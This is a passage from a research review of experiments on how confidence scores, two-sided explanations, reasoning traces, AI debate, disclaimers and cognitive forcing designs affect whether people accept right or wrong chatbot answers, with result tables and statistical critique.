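The difference in correct judgments was not significant, but the other three differences were. U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but its effect on how well they judged what they found is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't show how much the explanations themselves helped, because U-Lens pointed to smaller pieces of text and put them in order.

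Several participants worried about the text that U-Lens left unmarked. One said there was no way they would check an unmarked sentence, even if it contained an error. The published results don't include the share of all errors that people found, so it is unclear how often they missed errors in unmarked text. Mei and colleagues generated the responses with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and chose ones with a moderate number of errors. A stronger model would make fewer errors, and they might be harder to predict.

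### Why confidence can work where prose fails

A good confidence estimate indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong, which a fluent justification does not. Readers can use it without understanding the subject, a major advantage over an explanation they have to check. The probabilities Cohen and colleagues displayed with visual puzzles may have helped for this reason, although the improvement in recovery from wrong answers was not statistically significant.

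A confidence estimate helps only if people interpret it as intended. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will probably check too little. Confidence expressed in words can also be misread. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning with "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those beginning with "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, though many speakers would use the two phrases interchangeably. A chatbot could avoid some of this confusion by giving a track record, such as "about 85 of every 100 answers with this label are right", if the developer has measured it.

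Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can't separate right from wrong answers that have the same score. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, marking 900 of them 99% confident and 100 of them 90% confident. Nine answers in the first group and ten in the second are wrong. A user who checks only the second group can find more than half of the errors with a tenth of the work, but can't tell from the scores which nine answers in the first group are wrong.

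## Does it help to show the case against an answer, or to slow the reader down?

A confidence score can warn readers that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't explain why. A chatbot could give reasons by arguing against its answer as well as for it. Designers have also tried slowing readers down, for example by making them decide for themselves before they see the answer.

### Letting the arguments compete

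LLMs can write a plausible justification for almost any answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT justified both the right and the wrong answer to every question, and readers rated the two justifications almost equally. An argument is no evidence that an answer is right if the reader would have seen an equally good argument for a wrong answer. A two-sided explanation shows the case for and against an answer together, so the reader can compare them.

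This idea resembles debate, a method for supervising advanced AI that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which is right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that debate works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive than false ones.

When a model argues both for and against a claim, a reader who knows nothing about the subject can sometimes see which case is better. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had ChatGPT produce both cases for the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The case in favor cited Voyager 2 and 14 known moons. The case against counted proposed future missions as visits and treated having 14 moons as contradicting having more than 13.

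Other false arguments have no fault that a reader could spot from the texts alone. For a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, ChatGPT wrote one text supporting the claim and another that correctly put him fifth.

### A test with fact-checking

Si and colleagues had 80 people judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and reached the right verdict 78% of the time. People in the two-sided group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, but not its verdict.

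The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict. The d′ values, calculated from these averages, measure how well people's judgments separated ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
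| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

Two-sided explanations made people much less likely to repeat ChatGPT's mistakes, but also less likely to agree with it when it was right. People's d′, a measure of how well they could tell when ChatGPT was right, was almost the same as with one-sided explanations, so they seem to have just followed it less often. That is understandable, since they could no longer see its verdict. Each group had only 16 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference in d′.

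About 42% of the reasons people gave for their decisions about two-sided explanations concerned which side seemed stronger. Another 27% were that both sides supported the same answer, which happened because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong one. Newer models may be better at arguing for whichever side a prompt requests, which would remove that clue.

Reading the Wikipedia passages worked about as well as reading the two-sided explanations. It took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

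### Traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues compared two-sided explanations with the kinds of text that reasoning models produce. They split their 125 participants into five groups and gave each person eight of the entrance-exam problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of added text: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, a one-sided justification by DeepSeek V3, or V3's arguments for and against the answer. Unlike Si and colleagues' participants, people in the two-sided group knew which answer the AI had given.

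| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust (share of accepted answers that were wrong) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (bare answer) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |

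Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications increase false trust, and that only two-sided explanations help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support either conclusion. False trust was highest with the bare answer. They acknowledge this and suggest that participants knew too little to judge an answer without any supporting text. With full traces, people accepted many more right answers than with the bare answer, and no more wrong ones. Their d′ was as high as with two-sided explanations.

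People accepted the fewest wrong answers with two-sided explanations and the most with one-sided justifications. Compared with the bare answer, two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The paper says only two-sided explanations did this, but the trace summaries had the same effect to a smaller degree.

Even that difference could be due to chance. Each group saw only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between two groups' rates of accepting them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the largest such gap is 11 points. The largest gap in d′, between the full trace and the bare answer, is about 1.6 standard errors, also too small to rule out chance. The experiment gives some reason to think that two-sided explanations and full traces both help, but it can't show which helps more.

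If full traces do help, one reason may be that they show the model's hesitations. In the paper's example, R1 repeatedly checks whether a rule applies and corrects an intermediate step. Such hesitations can be useful even if the trace isn't faithful, as long as they are more common before wrong answers. Commercial chatbots usually show summaries, which leave out most of the hesitations.

The same example shows a weakness of two-sided explanations. R1 had solved the problem correctly, but the prompt required V3 to argue against the answer anyway. V3 listed possible mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution or getting a sign wrong, although R1 had made none of them. Readers who can follow the calculation may notice this, but others may take the list as a reason to doubt the answer.

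This may be why two-sided explanations did worst on problems that participants said they could answer immediately. On those problems, participants judged 80.0% of bare answers correctly, compared with 61.5% of answers with a two-sided explanation. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, they judged 47.4% of bare answers correctly and 64.0% of those with a two-sided explanation. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, full traces did slightly better, at 58.9% compared with 56.7% for two-sided explanations. These subgroups are smaller still, so the differences are only suggestive.

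### Conversations and debates

Readers might get more from two-sided arguments if they could ask questions about them. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone, then discussed the question with an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, spending about seven minutes per question. Everyone knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers.

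People who read the arguments ended with 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone, but the arguments brought no significant overall improvement. Readers of the arguments moved less towards the model's preferred answer and, in an unplanned analysis, did better on the questions the model got wrong. However, their stated probabilities matched the truth less well than the other group's.

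Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The copies argued over statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and each had three turns to make its case and answer the other side. People picked the statement they thought was true before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people could question a single copy that argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

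Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that debate can help people supervise AI. But the people who read debates started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the comparison group about 80. With groups that small, the difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

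### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

Adding a counterargument gives people more to read. Bo and colleagues tested three smaller changes to GPT-4o's advice in their experiment with 400 people:

- **Disclaimer:** a sentence at the end reminded people to verify the information, as the model might not know their full situation.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** red and pink shading marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
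- **Unstated answer:** the advice argued for an answer without naming it, so people had to work out which one it supported.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the law school questions when it differed from their own, with d′ calculated from these averages:

| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
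| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Both highlighting and leaving the answer unstated significantly reduced overreliance, but people also tended to follow right advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

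A sentence that is identical every time seems unlikely to help people tell good advice from bad, and there are other reasons to doubt that this one did. The law school task had only two questions. Bo and colleagues also tested the three changes on a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, and none of them significantly improved the ratio there. Across both tasks, they compared this ratio with the ratio for ordinary advice 12 times, so one result with p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Liao and Sundar's similarly simple warning icon did not reduce trust in false health advice.

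Even if the effect is real, it may not last. Bo and colleagues note that people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, and regular chatbot users have already seen many of them.

People had to work hardest when the answer was left unstated. In the bean-jar study, the researchers removed the last step of the model's calculation, so people had to do it themselves to find out what the model recommended. This nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Some people may have decided that it wasn't worth doing the arithmetic to get the advice.

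None of the three changes significantly affected how many law school questions people got right. Someone who rejects wrong advice on a five-option question may still choose another wrong answer. People also rated the advice as less helpful with each change.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Leaving the answer unstated is one cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick judgments and makes people think. Medicine has long used others, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient with an explanation, and its choice was wrong a quarter of the time.

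Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% with the immediate suggestion and 27% with the forcing designs, still well below the 49% who found it with no AI.

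Across all the meals, however, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Judging from these averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain when it was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing was more helpful for people who enjoy mental effort. They saw this difference in finding the best replacement, but both groups got much better at identifying the right ingredient to remove.

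Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Having users answer before they see an LLM's advice isn't a complete solution either. All of Bo and colleagues' participants did this, but when ordinary advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, they still switched to it more than half the time.

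*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial that tested whether it matters if the AI or the clinician gives an opinion first. Seventy clinicians worked on diagnostic cases, most of them with a customized version of GPT. Their average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. In both AI groups, the system also compared the two opinions and pointed out where they disagreed, which may have mattered more than the order.

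Forcing questions can also direct attention to the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some first had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews, people found the question about changing a step more helpful, which again suggests that users' opinions are a poor guide to what protects them from overreliance.

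Any benefit may depend on what people have to think about. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, people using one chatbot that drew attention to their own reasons for a decision still kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

Chatbots increasingly ask users about their needs before answering. These clarifying questions also slow the conversation down, but they make people think about their own preferences instead of the answer's quality. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect on 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half of the participants answered two questions before each recommendation, and the rest received it immediately.

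Each task had three fixed requirements, which stayed on the screen. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of these requirements. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but one recommended lock took two weeks to deliver. The recommendation still matched the person's stated preferences, such as wanting to install the lock themselves.

People who had answered questions accepted 76% of the correct recommendations without changes, compared with 61% for those who hadn't. They also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. Calculated from these averages, d′, a measure of how well people told correct recommendations from faulty ones, was 0.66 with questions and 0.56 without. The questions therefore mainly seem to have made people readier to accept any recommendation. People spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation after answering questions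 and 81 seconds without them.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because people's answers to the assistant's questions made the recommendations fit their preferences better. But the better fit can't explain why people accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with a mistake on another topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel understood, so they see less need to check. Ratings of trust did not differ between the two groups.

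### The price in right answers and time

Most of these methods make people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their net effect depends on how often the AI is right. The table shows both changes in percentage points and the AI accuracy at which they cancel out. Above that accuracy, the method leads to fewer correct decisions.

| Change in presentation | Fewer right answers accepted | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Break-even accuracy |
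|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided instead of one-sided explanation (Si and colleagues) | 14 | 21 | 60% |
| Two-sided instead of one-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | 6 | 11 | 64% |
| Uncertainty highlighting (Bo and colleagues) | 14 | 18 | 56% |
| Unstated answer (Bo and colleagues) | 8 | 19 | 70% |

The figures for Bo and colleagues cover only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer, and they count rejecting wrong advice as correct even if the person's own answer was wrong. All four break-even points are below the accuracy of a good chatbot on everyday questions. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones would make people reject about 13 more right answers and two more wrong ones in every 100, at the rates Si and colleagues found. At Palod and colleagues' rates, people would reject about six more right answers and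 one more wrong one. The change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least five or six times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

It helps with some questions, such as when a voter registration deadline falls. The experiments on two-sided explanations made people either accept or reject an answer, so they couldn't show whether seeing the case against an answer would lead people to check a reliable source.

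Two-sided explanations also take time to read. Palod and colleagues' could be up to 500 words long, twice the limit for one-sided ones, which is too much for someone checking a small fact. Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when the answer is probably right and source passages when it probably isn't. A chatbot could likewise show two-sided explanations only when its estimated chance of being right falls below about 60%. That would spare readers many unnecessary objections, but they would see no case against the wrong answers the model was most confident about.
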